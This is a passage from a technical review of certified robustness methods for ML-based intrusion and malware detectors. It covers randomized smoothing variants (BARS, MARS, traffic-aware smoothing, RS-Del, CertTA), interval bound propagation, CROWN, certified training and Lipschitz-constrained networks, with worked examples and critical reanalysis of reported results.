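The operator's radius of 0.187 is the distance from the center of the L∞ box to its corners. A certificate that covers a budget of ε on each of d features needs an L2 radius of at least ε√d. The operator can restrict the noise to the 14 controllable features, because the theorem still holds when the other 11 stay fixed.

The table applies this formula to larger numbers of features. The last column gives the noise needed to reach the radius when 90% of the votes agree, ignoring sampling error.

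| Features an attacker can change | Radius needed for ε = 0.05 | σ needed |
|---|---|---|
| 14, as in the operator's data | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| 80, about as many as CICFlowMeter computes | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| 300, as in York University's dataset | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| 24,222, as in the malware detector of Dyrmishi and colleagues | 7.8 | 6.1 |

Every feature ranges from 0 to 1, so noise with a standard deviation of 6.1 would hide almost all of the file's original feature values. A defender who wants an L∞ certificate should therefore remove features that add little to accuracy and hold constant those that the attacker really can't change.

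CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 colour values, so an L2 certificate needs a radius of 1.74 to cover the usual L∞ budget of 8/255. In the experiments of Cohen and colleagues, certified accuracy had already fallen to 14% or less at a radius of 1.5. PGD training reached about 50% under AutoAttack at the same L∞ budget in Pan and Yao's benchmark. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the networks differ and a certificate is a much stronger claim than surviving an attack. But the L2 certificate also covers perturbations that the defender doesn't care about, since most of the L2 ball lies outside the L∞ box.

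Redundant inputs can tolerate more noise. Cohen and colleagues prove that doubling an image's height and width allows twice the σ and twice the certified radius, because averaging each group of four pixels halves the noise. But the image then has four times as many pixels, so ε√d also doubles and the certificate covers the same L∞ budget. Only some flow features are redundant, such as the mean packet size in a dataset that also stores the byte and packet counts.

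### Certificates from fewer votes

The simplest saving is to use a smaller sample and accept a smaller radius. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, derived a rule for how much radius this loses. If most inputs have a top-class probability of at least 0.7, the average radius from N votes, as a share of what unlimited votes would give, is about

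1 − 1.64z/√N,

where z is 3.29 for α = 0.001. The rule gives 46% for 100 votes and 95% for 10,000. They tested it on a model that answers questions about images, with a second model judging whether each answer was harmful. Using 100 votes instead of 10,000 kept about half of the average radius and lost about 15% of the certified accuracy.

Seferis and colleagues also found that running the noisy copies in parallel made small samples almost as fast as ordinary use. On four A100 accelerators, up to about 50 copies took 1.6 seconds, 100 took 2.8 seconds and 1,000 took 38 seconds. This requires spare hardware capacity, and they point out that it may not help a service that already fills its batches with other queries. An intrusion detector on a busy network is one such service.

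A defender can also stop collecting votes once the result is clear. Checking an ordinary confidence bound after every vote would be invalid, because each check adds another chance of error. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024) uses confidence sequences, which are bounds that all hold at once with probability 1 − α. One version checks only after 2, 4, 8, 16, ... votes and allows an error probability of α/(k(k + 1)) at the check after 2^k votes, so that the total over all checks is α.

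Suppose the operator wants to know only whether a flow has a radius of at least 0.187, with σ = 0.25, which requires a lower bound of 0.773. If every vote agrees, the bound is 0.725 after 32 votes and 0.847 after 64, so the procedure stops at 64 instead of continuing to 10,000. The guarantee for each input is as strong as before. In the comparison by Lin and colleagues, a confidence-sequence method cut the time per CIFAR-10 image from 9.8 to 1.2 seconds with nearly the same certified accuracy. *Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) extends confidence sequences to models that return scores instead of votes.

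Early stopping saves much less if the defender wants the full radius of every input. *RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested two adaptive methods that estimate this radius. They still averaged 5,883 and 7,281 votes per CIFAR-10 image, out of a maximum of 10,000.

*RRISE* replaces the vote with a prediction of its result. The defender first runs the full vote on every training input, then trains a second model, the surrogate, to predict the vote shares from the unaltered input. The defender then measures how far the surrogate overestimates the winning share on separate calibration inputs, and subtracts a safety margin from every later prediction. A certificate takes one forward pass, and certified accuracy stayed within 0.84 percentage points of that of a vote with 10,000 copies.

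Preparing the surrogate takes a lot of computation because every training image needs its own full vote. On the four image datasets, the method used less computation than full voting only after 50,000 to 100,000 certificates, roughly the number of training images in each. If the operator used all 10 million flows for training, that point would come after around 10 million certificates, or a day of traffic.

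The guarantee is also weaker. The main comparison allowed a failure probability of 0.25, although Park and colleagues also tested levels down to 0.01. More importantly, this probability is an average over inputs that resemble the calibration data, whereas a real vote has the same failure probability on every input. An attacker could search for flows on which the surrogate is overconfident.

Lin and colleagues avoid both voting over noisy copies and training on noisy inputs. Their method approximates the model as linear around the input, calculates how the noise would spread the model's scores, and samples from a simple distribution fitted to the result. It took 0.7 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, and on a Raspberry Pi it was up to 494 times faster than voting.

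They report 85.4% certified accuracy at radius 0 for a classifier trained without noise. When they ran the actual vote on such a classifier at the same σ, accuracy was 8.4%. With 100,000 votes per image, sampling error can't explain that difference, so the higher figure probably describes the linear approximation and not the smoothed classifier that the theorem covers. The method's confidence bound accounts for sampling error but not for approximation error. Until someone bounds the approximation error too, the operator should treat the method's radii as estimates and use early stopping where a flow needs a certificate.

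## Adapting smoothing to network traffic and program files

Adding equal noise to every feature gives a certificate that covers a ball around the input, with the same tolerance in every direction. This works for images, where every feature is a colour value on the same scale. A network flow record, however, mixes byte counts, times, rates and yes-or-no flags. A program file is a sequence of bytes, and adding Gaussian noise to a byte value makes little sense. Several methods change the noise to suit the data, which also changes what the certificate covers.

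### Why equal noise suits traffic badly

A certified ball can extend only to the nearest point where the vote changes, so the most sensitive feature limits all the others. Suppose a detector changes its answer when one feature moves by 0.02 but doesn't change it when the connection's duration moves by 0.4. The certified radius is then at most 0.02 for both. *BARS* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) measured such differences in a classifier of denial-of-service floods. The limit averaged 0.19 across features but was only 0.05 for the number of bytes in the sender's initial TCP window.

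Gaussian noise turns a TCP flag of 0 into a value such as 0.2 or −0.3, which no real flow has. If the detector rounds the result, noise with σ = 0.25 flips the flag in about 2% of copies. An attacker who sets the flag changes it by 1, so a certificate needs a radius of at least 1 to cover the change. With 200 votes, the largest possible radius is 1.83σ, so σ would have to be at least 0.55. With rounding, noise of that size flips each flag in about 18% of copies.

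Adding equal noise to every feature also disturbs those the attacker can't change, such as the size of the server's replies. The detector loses useful information so that the certificate can cover changes the attacker can't make.

### Noise fitted to the decision boundary

BARS, short for boundary-adaptive randomized smoothing, gives each feature its own amount of noise. In its linear version, feature i receives standard Gaussian noise multiplied by a weight wᵢ. Dividing every feature by its weight turns this back into equal noise, so the ordinary smoothing theorem applies to the rescaled features. In the original units, the certificate covers every change δ with

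(δ₁/w₁)² + (δ₂/w₂)² + … + (δ_d/w_d)² ≤ Φ⁻¹(p)².

The ball has become an ellipsoid that is longer along the features with more noise. For example, suppose two features have weights 0.4 and 0.02, and 90% of the copies agree, so that Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28. The attacker can change the first feature by up to 0.51 or the second by up to 0.026. An attacker who changes the first by 0.3 can change the second by only 0.021.

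The linear version is therefore equivalent to choosing a better scale for each feature before adding equal noise. Wang and colleagues let an optimiser choose the scale in two stages:

1. The optimiser adjusts the weights so that the noisy copies gather near the decision boundary. It moves misclassified copies back towards the correct side and correctly classified copies towards the wrong side. A penalty on small weights keeps the noise from shrinking in features that the first two terms neglect. The detector itself doesn't change.
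2. The optimiser multiplies all the weights by a common factor, which starts at zero and grows for as long as the average certified radius on the training data keeps rising.

Wang and colleagues tested BARS on three detectors. Kitsune is trained to reconstruct normal packets and raises an alert when the reconstruction error is high. CADE flags traffic unlike any class in its training data. ACID sorts flows into known classes. CADE and ACID used flows from CIC-IDS-2018, and Kitsune used traffic from a network of smart devices. The table gives the average radius with 10,000 noisy copies per input. The "general" version replaces the Gaussian noise with other distributions.

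| Detector and class | Plain smoothing | BARS, linear | BARS, general | BARS, general, exact Gaussian function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitsune, harmless (Mirai data) | 0.195 | 0.341 | 0.421 | 0.164 |
| Kitsune, harmless (SSDP flood data) | 0.782 | 1.031 | 1.306 | 0.476 |
| CADE, harmless | 0.009 | 0.018 | 0.023 | 0.010 |
| CADE, infiltration | 0.094 | 0.175 | 0.231 | 0.163 |
| ACID, harmless | 0.312 | 0.395 | 0.484 | 0.230 |
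| ACID, botnet | 0.342 | 0.407 | 0.511 | 0.205 |

In all ten classes studied, the linear version's average radius was between 1.15 and 3.9 times that of plain smoothing. The general version did better still, but only with an approximation to the Gaussian distribution function that Wang and colleagues introduced to save time. With the exact function, its radii were smaller than those of plain smoothing in every Kitsune and ACID class.

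Wang and colleagues' method of averaging the radius also favours BARS. For each feature, they take the largest change the detector tolerates when all other features stay fixed, then average these limits. In the two-feature example, this gives (0.51 + 0.026)/2 ≈ 0.27, whereas a circle with the same area as the ellipse has a radius of only 0.11. One feature with a very large limit can raise the average a great deal without making the detector much harder to evade.

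The general version has a more serious weakness. Its theorem compares the vote on the original flow with a vote on the altered flow that uses different noise. If a function Ψ turns standard noise ε into the noise for a feature, the altered flow has to receive

Ψ(Ψ⁻¹(δ) + ε) − δ.

For the linear version, Ψ only multiplies by w, so this expression equals wε, the same noise as before. For other functions, the noise depends on the attacker's change δ, which the defender doesn't know. A real detector would use the same noise for every flow, and for these functions the theorem doesn't cover a vote taken with that noise.

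A similar problem can affect the linear version, because Wang and colleagues fit separate noise for each traffic class. A flow's true class is unknown in deployment, so the detector needs a rule for choosing the noise. If the attacker's change can alter that choice, the certificate no longer applies. An operator can avoid the problem by using one set of weights for all flows.

BARS doesn't certify inputs that Kitsune flags as abnormal or that CADE assigns to an unknown class. Kitsune's certificates therefore show that small changes to harmless traffic won't cause a false alarm, but not that an attack will still raise an alert after the attacker alters it. A larger radius around harmless traffic even means that the detector accepts a wider range of traffic as normal.

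The detector's design can affect the radius more than the noise's design. Kitsune divides its features among several small networks. When Wang and colleagues reduced these networks from 32 to 2, the average radius rose from 0.46 to 4.55. They adjusted the alert threshold to keep the F1 score, a measure that combines missed attacks and false alarms, at about 0.98.

Training on BARS's noise gives some protection against real attacks too. Wang and colleagues retrained ACID on noisy copies and attacked its detection of password-guessing traffic, changing each feature by up to 0.2. PGD succeeded every time before retraining, 48% of the time after training with equal noise, and 40% to 45% after training with BARS's noise. An attack that uses a neural network to generate the changes still succeeded 85% of the time against BARS and every time against equal noise.

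They also used small radii as a warning sign. Altered botnet flows that ACID had accepted as harmless tended to lie close to the boundary, so a threshold on the radius caught all of them, and 95% of the flows it flagged were real evasions. With plain smoothing, the threshold caught 84% of them, and 69% of the flagged flows were real evasions. However, the attack in this test didn't try to avoid the check, and an attacker who knows about it could push the flow further into the harmless region.

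### Certificates in several norms

*MARS* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) extends BARS with multi-order adaptive randomized smoothing, which measures how quickly the vote changes around the input as well as the vote itself. The method also adds radii in the L1 norm (the sum of the absolute changes) and in L∞.

The additional measurement can rule out the worst-case classifier that the ordinary certificate assumes. If the vote changes more slowly around the input than it would for that classifier, the certified radius can increase. A valid certificate must also allow for sampling error in the measured rate of change.

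MARS's gains over BARS are mostly small. Huang, whose 2025 dissertation includes MARS, reports an average increase of 12.23% in the L2 radius. The slides for the 2024 paper list the increase for each of the nine classes. Eight of the increases range from 0.03% to 7.5% and average about 2%. For the ninth class, password guessing against CADE, the radius rose 94%, from 0.24 to 0.47, which accounts for most of the 12.23% average.

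The new norms add less than they seem to, because simple conversions between norms would give similar radii. For most classes, the L2 radius is 9.11 times the L∞ radius, which is the ratio (√83) that the standard conversion from a ball to a box gives for 83 features. The L1 radii are nearly the same as the L2 radii, and any L2 radius also holds for L1 because an L1 region always fits inside an L2 ball of the same radius. These figures are for Gaussian noise. MARS can also use Laplace or uniform noise, and the best choice varied from class to class.

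Huang also divides the overall radius among the features, giving more to those that affect the prediction less. The weights for this division come from average gradients on the training data, and their mean is always at least 1. Unless all features are equally sensitive, at least one receives a limit larger than the certified radius. An operator should use these limits to identify fragile features, not as certificates.

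On ACID's botnet class, MARS raised accuracy under L∞ PGD attacks from 55% to 89%, compared with 82% for BARS. Against EAD, an attack that limits the L1 norm, accuracy was only 10%. That result is hard to reconcile with the certificates. The attack had an L1 budget of 1.0, and the average certified L1 radius for botnet flows was about 2.4, so most flows should have withstood it. The attack may have exceeded its budget, or the tested detector may have used different noise from the certified one. Anyone who uses the method should attack the exact classifier that was certified, since a successful attack inside the certified region reveals a mistake.

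Comparisons between papers are also unreliable. Huang measured a radius of 1.86 for BARS on ACID's harmless class, while Wang and colleagues measured 0.48. Plain smoothing had a radius of zero for most classes in Huang's tests. In the original study, where Wang and colleagues had tuned plain smoothing's noise level as well, its radius on ACID was about two-thirds of BARS's.

### Noise only on the features an attacker controls

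Li uses knowledge of the attacker, instead of an optimiser, to decide which features get noise. Traffic-aware smoothing adds equal noise to the features that the attacker sets directly and none to the rest. Which features those are depends on how each dataset defines them. Unlike CIC-IDS-2018, HIKARI-2021 (encrypted traffic) and RT-IoT2022 (smart devices) record the gaps between the sender's own packets, which the attacker controls directly. The attacker controls 25 of the 82 features in HIKARI-2021 and 27 of the 83 in RT-IoT2022.

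Li certified two language models with 8 billion parameters, Llama 3 and Qwen3, using σ = 0.25 and 200 votes per flow. Without noisy training, certified accuracy at a radius of 0.05 ranged from 14% to 57% on CIC-IDS-2018 and HIKARI-2021. Adding two noisy copies of every training flow raised it to 68% to 100%.

The same recipe failed on RT-IoT2022, where certified accuracy was 4% for Llama and 10% for Qwen. The Llama model abstained on 78% of the flows because its votes were too evenly split. With four noisy copies instead of two, the scores rose to 76% and 69%. But four copies lowered Llama's score on CIC-IDS-2018 from 76% to 61%, so the operator would have to tune the number of copies for each dataset and model.

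Li's largest reported advantage over equal noise, 72 percentage points, comes from an unfair comparison. The model was trained with noise on only the controllable features, then tested on flows with noise on every feature. The next table compares traffic-aware smoothing with models trained with noise on every feature.

| Dataset and model | Controllable features, 2 copies | All features, 2 copies | Controllable features, 4 copies | All features, 4 copies |
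|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS-2018, Llama | 76% | 57% | 61% | 45% |
| CIC-IDS-2018, Qwen | 68% | 64% | 74% | 68% |
| HIKARI-2021, Llama | 82% | 99% | 88% | 99% |
| HIKARI-2021, Qwen | 100% | 99% | 100% | 99% |
| RT-IoT2022, Llama | 4% | 67% | 76% | 58% |
| RT-IoT2022, Qwen | 10% | 60% | 69% | 52% |

On CIC-IDS-2018 with two copies, traffic-aware smoothing leads by 19 points for Llama and 4 for Qwen. If the defender chooses the better number of copies for each method, traffic-aware smoothing leads in five of the six rows, by 1 to 19 points, and trails by 11 points in the sixth. Li trained each model once and certified only 40 flows per class, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. The models with noise on all features also have a broader certificate, which covers changes to every feature.

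Another of Li's experiments suggests that matching the training noise to the test noise matters more than choosing the right features. Li took the models trained with noise on all features and certified them with noise on a random subset the same size as the controllable set. Average certified accuracy was 72%, compared with 70% for the controllable features. Choosing the controllable features still makes sense because the attacker can change them, even though they did not give higher scores.

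Smoothing only the controllable features also works with tree ensembles. XGBoost models trained without noisy flows had a certified accuracy of 53% to 74% on the three datasets. This makes smoothing a realistic option for the many security teams that don't use neural networks.

### When the other features change too

Li's certificate holds only while the other features keep their values, but a flow tool computes many features from the same packets. In the UNSW-NB15 exploit flow described earlier, the attacker sends 10 packets in 0.19 seconds. Sending one more packet in the same time raises the packet count to 11, shortens the average gap between the attacker's packets from 21 to 19 milliseconds, and raises the packet rate from 53 to 58 a second. In CIC-IDS-2018, the packet count is a controllable feature but gaps and rates are not, so the certificate doesn't cover even this small change.

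Li points out that the certificate also covers combinations of controllable features that real traffic can't produce. This extra coverage doesn't help when a controllable feature changes together with a feature outside the controllable set.

Combining Li's method with the linear version of BARS offers a partial remedy. Li tested noise of 0.25 on the controllable features and 0.05 on the others, and certified accuracy changed by at most 2 points. Li calculated the certificate only for the controllable features, but the ellipsoid formula would extend it to the rest.

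For the operator's data, suppose that each of the 14 controllable features can change by 0.05 and each of the 7 indirectly controlled features by 0.01. The formula requires

14 × (0.05/0.25)² + 7 × (0.01/0.05)² = 0.84 ≤ Φ⁻¹(p)²,

so the lower bound on p has to be 82% instead of 77%. With 200 votes, about 180 copies must agree instead of 173. If the indirectly controlled features can also change by 0.05, the required bound rises to 99.7%, which takes about 2,300 unanimous votes. Raising their noise to 0.25 would bring the bound back to 82%, but the model would have to classify much noisier flows. The operator can find out how far these features move by inserting and delaying packets in a sample of recorded flows and computing the features again.

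Five of the 14 controllable features are TCP flags. At σ = 0.25 with 200 votes, the largest available radius is 0.46, which is too small to cover an attacker who sets a single flag. Li also tested σ = 1, where the median radius for Llama on CIC-IDS-2018 was 0.96, so fewer than half of the flows with a certificate were protected against one changed flag.

### Random deletion for program files

*RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) replaces noise with deletion. (This is a different Huang from the developer of MARS.) To classify a file, the defender makes many copies, deletes each byte of each copy with probability q, and takes a vote on the shortened copies. The certificate gives the number of bytes, called the edit distance, that an attacker can insert, delete or overwrite without changing the result.

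The proof for overwritten bytes is short. Suppose the attacker overwrites r bytes. With probability q^r, the random deletion removes all r of them, and what remains could equally have come from the original file. The attacker can therefore affect at most a share 1 − q^r of the votes. If a share p of the copies of the original file received the winning label, that label keeps its majority as long as

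p − (1 − q^r) ≥ ½, or r ≤ log(1.5 − p) / log q.

The same formula covers any mixture of insertions, deletions and overwritten bytes. The table gives the resulting certificates for a file of 1 million bytes, ignoring sampling error.

| Share of bytes deleted | Bytes left in each copy | Edits covered if all copies agree | Edits covered if 90% agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100,000 | 6 | 4 |
| 99% | 10,000 | 68 | 50 |
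| 99.5% | 5,000 | 138 | 101 |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 692 | 510 |

The method only works if a detector can recognise malware from a tiny, random fraction of its bytes. MalConv, a neural network that reads raw bytes, can do this after training on shortened files. Huang, Marchant and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 91% at an edit distance of 128 bytes, running the model about 1,000 times per file. With a simple majority vote, certifying that distance requires deleting at least 99.46% of the bytes.

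Deletion also saves computation. If running time is proportional to input length, processing 1,000 copies that each keep 0.5% of the bytes takes about as long as processing the full file five times. Gaussian smoothing doesn't provide this saving because every noisy copy is as long as the original.

But malware authors change far more than 128 bytes. The attacks used to train GreedyBlock altered about 1% of a file, which is 10,000 bytes out of a million. To certify that many edits, the defender would have to delete all but about 69 bytes. This holds for a file of any size, because the number of edits grows in proportion to the file. Smoothing by deletion can therefore certify small patches to a program but not large blocks of added code.

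Huang, Marchant and colleagues describe two ways to improve the method. The defender can use a disassembler to group the bytes into instructions and header fields, and delete whole groups. Changing one instruction then counts as one edit, however many bytes it has. The defender can also require fewer votes for a "malicious" verdict than for a "harmless" one. With 99.5% deletion, lowering the threshold from 50% to 10% of the votes raises the largest certificate for a malicious file from 138 edits to 459. It also causes more false alarms and weakens the certificates for harmless files, though attackers have little reason to alter those.

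### Inserted packets

A network flow is also a sequence, and inserting a packet is one of the easiest changes an attacker can make. Jin and Apostolaki, who developed PANTS, object to certificates like those from BARS because a single inserted packet can take a flow outside the certified region.

For example, if the largest packet in a flow is 100 bytes and the feature's range runs to 1,500, inserting one 1,500-byte packet changes the scaled feature by 0.93. The average limit per feature for ACID's botnet class was at most 0.51, even with BARS's general version. An extra packet tends to change averages and totals less, but it can move maximums, minimums and flags across their whole range.

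Counting edits to the packet sequence avoids these jumps. If the detector reads the packets themselves, the defender can delete random packets instead of random bytes. Under the deletion formula, covering three inserted packets requires deleting at least 79% of the flow's packets. A flow of 1,000 packets would still have about 200 left in each copy, which may be enough, but a flow of 10 would have only about two. If each packet's record includes the time since the previous packet, inserting a packet also changes the next record, which counts as a second edit.

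*CertTA* (2025) certifies traffic classifiers against packet padding, delays and inserted packets together, and tests its smoothing method on six traffic-analysis models. This answers the objection as long as the attacker stays within the certified amounts of padding, delay and insertion. Because an attacker can exceed those amounts, CertTA also uses anomaly detectors, which offer no proof but are more likely to notice a flow the more the attacker has to alter it.

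The operator would need packet records to use this kind of certificate, because a table of flow features no longer shows where a packet was inserted. The table below lists what each method's certificate covers.

| Method | Changes the certificate covers | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Plain smoothing | Any changes to the features within one L2 radius | The most sensitive feature limits all the others |
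| BARS, linear version | Changes within an ellipsoid, with a separate limit for each feature | Altered flows that receive different noise from the original |
| BARS, general version | Changes to a flow whose noise depends on the attacker's change | The vote that a real detector would run |
| MARS | Any changes to the features within an L1, L2 or L∞ radius | The limits for single features are estimates |
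| Traffic-aware smoothing | Changes to the controllable features while all others stay the same | Packet changes that also alter gaps and rates |
| CertTA | Padding, delays and inserted packets, up to certified amounts | Larger changes, which need a separate anomaly detector |
| RS-Del | A certified number of inserted, deleted or overwritten bytes | Attacks that change thousands of bytes |

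## Certificates computed from the model itself

With randomized smoothing, the defender has to run the model many times to learn how its answer changes near an input. A defender who has the model's weights can calculate this instead. These certificates need no sampling and have no chance of error apart from rounding, and the fastest take one or two forward passes. But the model has to meet much stricter requirements, which most existing detectors don't.

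### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) starts with a range for each input feature and computes, layer by layer, the range that each neuron's output can take. A range has a centre μ and a radius r, which is half its width. If a layer multiplies its inputs by a weight matrix W and adds b, its outputs have

centre Wμ + b and radius |W|r,

where |W| is W with every weight made positive. The radius uses absolute values because an attacker can push each input in whichever direction moves the output most. ReLU, the activation function that sets negative results to zero, never decreases as its input rises, so the defender can apply it to the two ends of the range.

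For example, suppose a flow has two scaled features, x₁ = 0.42 and x₂ = 0.40, and an attacker can change each by 0.05. The detector's two neurons compute ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and ReLU(x₁ − x₂). Its score is the first minus the second minus 0.65, and a positive score means "malicious". The unaltered flow scores 0.82 − 0.02 − 0.65 = 0.15. IBP proceeds as follows:

1. Before ReLU, the neurons have centres 0.82 and 0.02, and both have a radius of 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10. Their ranges are 0.72 to 0.92 and −0.08 to 0.12.
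2. ReLU leaves the first range alone and turns the second into 0 to 0.12, with centre 0.06 and radius 0.06.
3. The score has centre 0.82 − 0.06 − 0.65 = 0.11 and radius 0.10 + 0.06 = 0.16, so it lies between −0.05 and 0.27.

The range includes negative scores, so IBP can't certify the flow, even though the lowest score an attacker can reach is 0.05. The bound is loose because it combines the first neuron's lowest output, which requires x₁ = 0.37, with the second neuron's highest, which requires x₁ = 0.47.

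This error grows with every layer. A neuron with 128 inputs and weights of typical size 0.1 gets a radius about 13 times the average radius of its inputs. In reality, many of the changes in its inputs would cancel out.

IBP allows a different perturbation budget for each feature. The operator can set it to 0.05 for the 14 controllable features, 0.01 for the 7 that respond indirectly and 0 for the other 4. The certificate then covers exactly the box these budgets define, without the conversion to an L2 radius that smoothing needs. The calculation takes about two forward passes, one with the original weights and one with their absolute values. For the operator's small network, that is 47,000 operations per flow, or half a second of computation for a day's 10 million flows.

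### Linear relaxation and exact verification

CROWN, a linear relaxation method, tightens the bounds by keeping track of how each neuron depends on the inputs. It replaces every ReLU whose input could be positive or negative with two straight lines, one that is never below the function and one that is never above it. In the example, the second neuron's input z runs from −0.08 to 0.12, and the upper line joins the function's values at those two ends:

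ReLU(z) ≤ 0.6(z + 0.08).

Substituting this line and z = x₁ − x₂ gives

score ≥ 0.4x₁ + 1.6x₂ − 0.698.

The right-hand side has a minimum of 0.01, at x₁ = 0.37 and x₂ = 0.35, so the flow has a certificate.

Branch-and-bound verification removes the remaining error by considering the two cases separately. If x₁ is at least x₂, the score is 2x₂ − 0.65, which is never below 0.05. If x₁ is smaller, the score is x₁ + x₂ − 0.65, which is never below 0.07. The table also shows what happens if the detector subtracts 0.68 instead of 0.65.

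| Method | Lowest score proved, subtracting 0.65 | Lowest score proved, subtracting 0.68 |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | −0.05 | −0.08 |
| CROWN | 0.01 | −0.02 |
| Branch-and-bound | 0.05 | 0.02 |

The extra precision takes more computing time. CROWN needs a separate calculation for each neuron beyond the first layer. For the small network, this takes roughly 0.85 million operations per flow, the equivalent of 36 forward passes. Branch-and-bound may have to split every ReLU that CROWN leaves undecided, and 20 undecided neurons could require about a million cases. A good verifier examines far fewer because it drops a case once its bound is positive, but the maximum number of cases still grows exponentially with the number of undecided neurons. In practice, defenders set a time limit and treat unfinished inputs as uncertified.

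The verifier α,β-CROWN combines linear bounds with splitting into cases. The α parameters adjust the slopes of the lower lines to give the best bound. The β parameters include the conditions of each split, such as x₁ ≥ x₂, in the bound. The verifier can process many cases at once on graphics cards.

Branch-and-bound can finish with an exact answer only if the activation functions consist of straight pieces, as ReLU does. Sigmoid, tanh, GELU and softmax are curved, so no finite number of splits makes the network linear. Some verifiers can still bound these functions, but others don't support them. GELU also dips below zero before it rises, so IBP can't bound it using only the two ends of the input interval. An operator who wants exact certificates should choose ReLU before training.

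### Certified training

Interval bound propagation (IBP) rarely proves anything about a network that wasn't trained with it. De Palma and colleagues trained a seven-layer network on CIFAR-10 using ten-step PGD with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The network withstood AutoAttack on 40% of the test images, but IBP couldn't certify any of them.

Certified training therefore puts the bound into the loss. For each example, the defender computes a lower bound on the score difference between the correct class and every other class, and trains on the loss that these differences would give. No permitted change can cause a higher loss, so

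loss under a PGD attack ≤ true worst-case loss ≤ IBP loss.

PGD training minimises the left-hand side, and certified training minimises the right-hand side. By the earlier counts, a step of pure IBP training takes about 12N operations, twice as many as ordinary training, while ten-step PGD takes 46N. Twenty passes over the operator's 10 million flows would take about half a minute of arithmetic for the small network.

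Clean accuracy falls because training narrows the intervals by making the network less sensitive to its inputs, including to real differences between harmless and malicious flows. De Palma and colleagues describe this loss as significant. Training usually starts without perturbations and gradually raises the perturbation budget.

Hybrid methods reduce this loss by combining the two sides of the inequality. One of them, Exp-IBP, minimises

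(adversarial loss)^(1−α) × (IBP loss)^α,

where α sets the weight of the bound. The exponent matters for deep networks. In an 18-layer network, the initial IBP loss was more than 10¹⁰ times as large as in the seven-layer one. A weighted sum of the two losses would be almost all IBP loss unless the weight were tiny. With α = 0.1, the exponent turns a factor of 10¹⁰ into a factor of 10.

De Palma and colleagues tested whether certified training also improves resistance to real attacks. The table gives the seven-layer network's accuracy under AutoAttack, with the accuracy IBP could certify in brackets. Exp-IBP used single-step attacks here, and the researchers chose α to maximise accuracy under attack.

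| Training method | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIFAR-10, 16/255 | CIFAR-10, 24/255 | CIFAR-100, 24/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-step PGD | 37.3% (0%) | 18.2% (0%) | 11.5% (0%) | 5.5% (0%) |
| Ten-step PGD | 40.1% (0%) | 21.1% (0%) | 15.1% (0%) | 6.2% (0%) |
| Exp-IBP | 38.4% (0%) | 20.7% (20.6%) | 14.8% (not listed) | 3.3% (3.1%) |
| Pure IBP | 29.4% (29.0%) | 21.7% (21.6%) | 16.7% (16.6%) | 3.8% (3.7%) |

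At the largest perturbation size on CIFAR-10, pure IBP beat ten-step PGD and certified nearly every image that withstood the attack. Its lead at 16/255 is within the uncertainty of the runs. PGD was clearly better on CIFAR-100, which De Palma and colleagues attribute to the larger number of classes. When certified training prevented catastrophic overfitting, it sometimes also made the model considerably less robust to smaller changes.

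The paper also proposes a faster substitute called ForwAbs, which penalises the width of the output range, ignoring the effect of ReLU. This width depends only on the weights and the budget, so the defender needs to compute it only once per batch. ForwAbs kept most of the robustness but gave almost no interval certificates.

A flow detector has few classes and can use a shallow network, which are the conditions in which IBP did best. Nowroozi, Taheri and colleagues applied IBP to intrusion detection in *Verifying the robustness of machine learning based intrusion detection against adversarial perturbation*. The operator would still have to measure how much IBP reduces clean accuracy on real traffic.

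### Lipschitz-limited networks

Another kind of certificate comes from a limit on how fast the whole network can change. A network has Lipschitz constant L if moving the input by a distance d never moves the vector of class scores by more than L × d. If the top class leads the runner-up by a margin m, the prediction can't change within an L2 radius of

R = m / (√2 L).

The √2 appears because an attacker can lower one score and raise another at the same time. For a detector with a single score, the radius is the size of the score divided by L. In both cases, the defender calculates L once, after training, so each certificate takes one forward pass.

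The simplest upper limit on L is the product of the largest factors by which each layer can stretch a vector. In the two-feature detector, both layers have a factor of √2, so L is at most 2 and the radius is 0.15/2 = 0.075. The corners of the attacker's box are 0.071 away, so this certificate covers the whole box, which IBP failed to certify.

The product works well here because the first layer stretches every direction equally. In most networks, successive layers stretch different directions most, so the product can far exceed the true constant. ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin (2025) note in *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* that computing the exact constant is NP-hard even for shallow ReLU networks. Semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation, gives tighter limits, but its running time grows with the cube of the number of activations.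 That should be manageable for the 192 hidden neurons of the operator's network but not for millions.

Large Lipschitz networks therefore use orthogonal weight matrices, which rotate or reflect vectors without changing their length. Each layer then has a factor of exactly 1, and so does the product. The difficulty is keeping the matrices orthogonal during training. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, build each matrix from a smaller unconstrained matrix V:

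W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ.

This matrix reverses every direction that V's columns span and leaves the perpendicular directions alone, so it preserves length. Some earlier methods only approximated orthogonality, through repeated calculations. Lai and colleagues found that one of them could produce layers that weren't orthogonal, which would invalidate the certificates. Their network, BRONet, avoids such approximations.

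Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, scaled the approach to more than a billion parameters. They update each orthogonal matrix with a small rotation and correct the accumulated rounding errors once per pass over the data. They also replace convolutions, which combine neighbouring parts of an image, with shifts that preserve length. The table gives their ImageNet comparison, with training times for a machine with eight H100 accelerators.

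| Model | Parameters | Minutes per pass | Clean / certified accuracy, radius 36/255 | Clean / certified accuracy, radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet (2023) | 51 million | 5.3 | 45.6% / 35.0% | 18.8% / 14.2% |
| BRONet | 86 million | 10.5 | 49.3% / 37.6% | – |
| BRONet with generated images | 86 million | – | 52.3% / 40.7% | – |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 8.9 | 55.9% / 40.3% | 40.2% / 21.1% |
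| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 17.8 | 57.0% / 41.2% | 41.0% / 22.4% |

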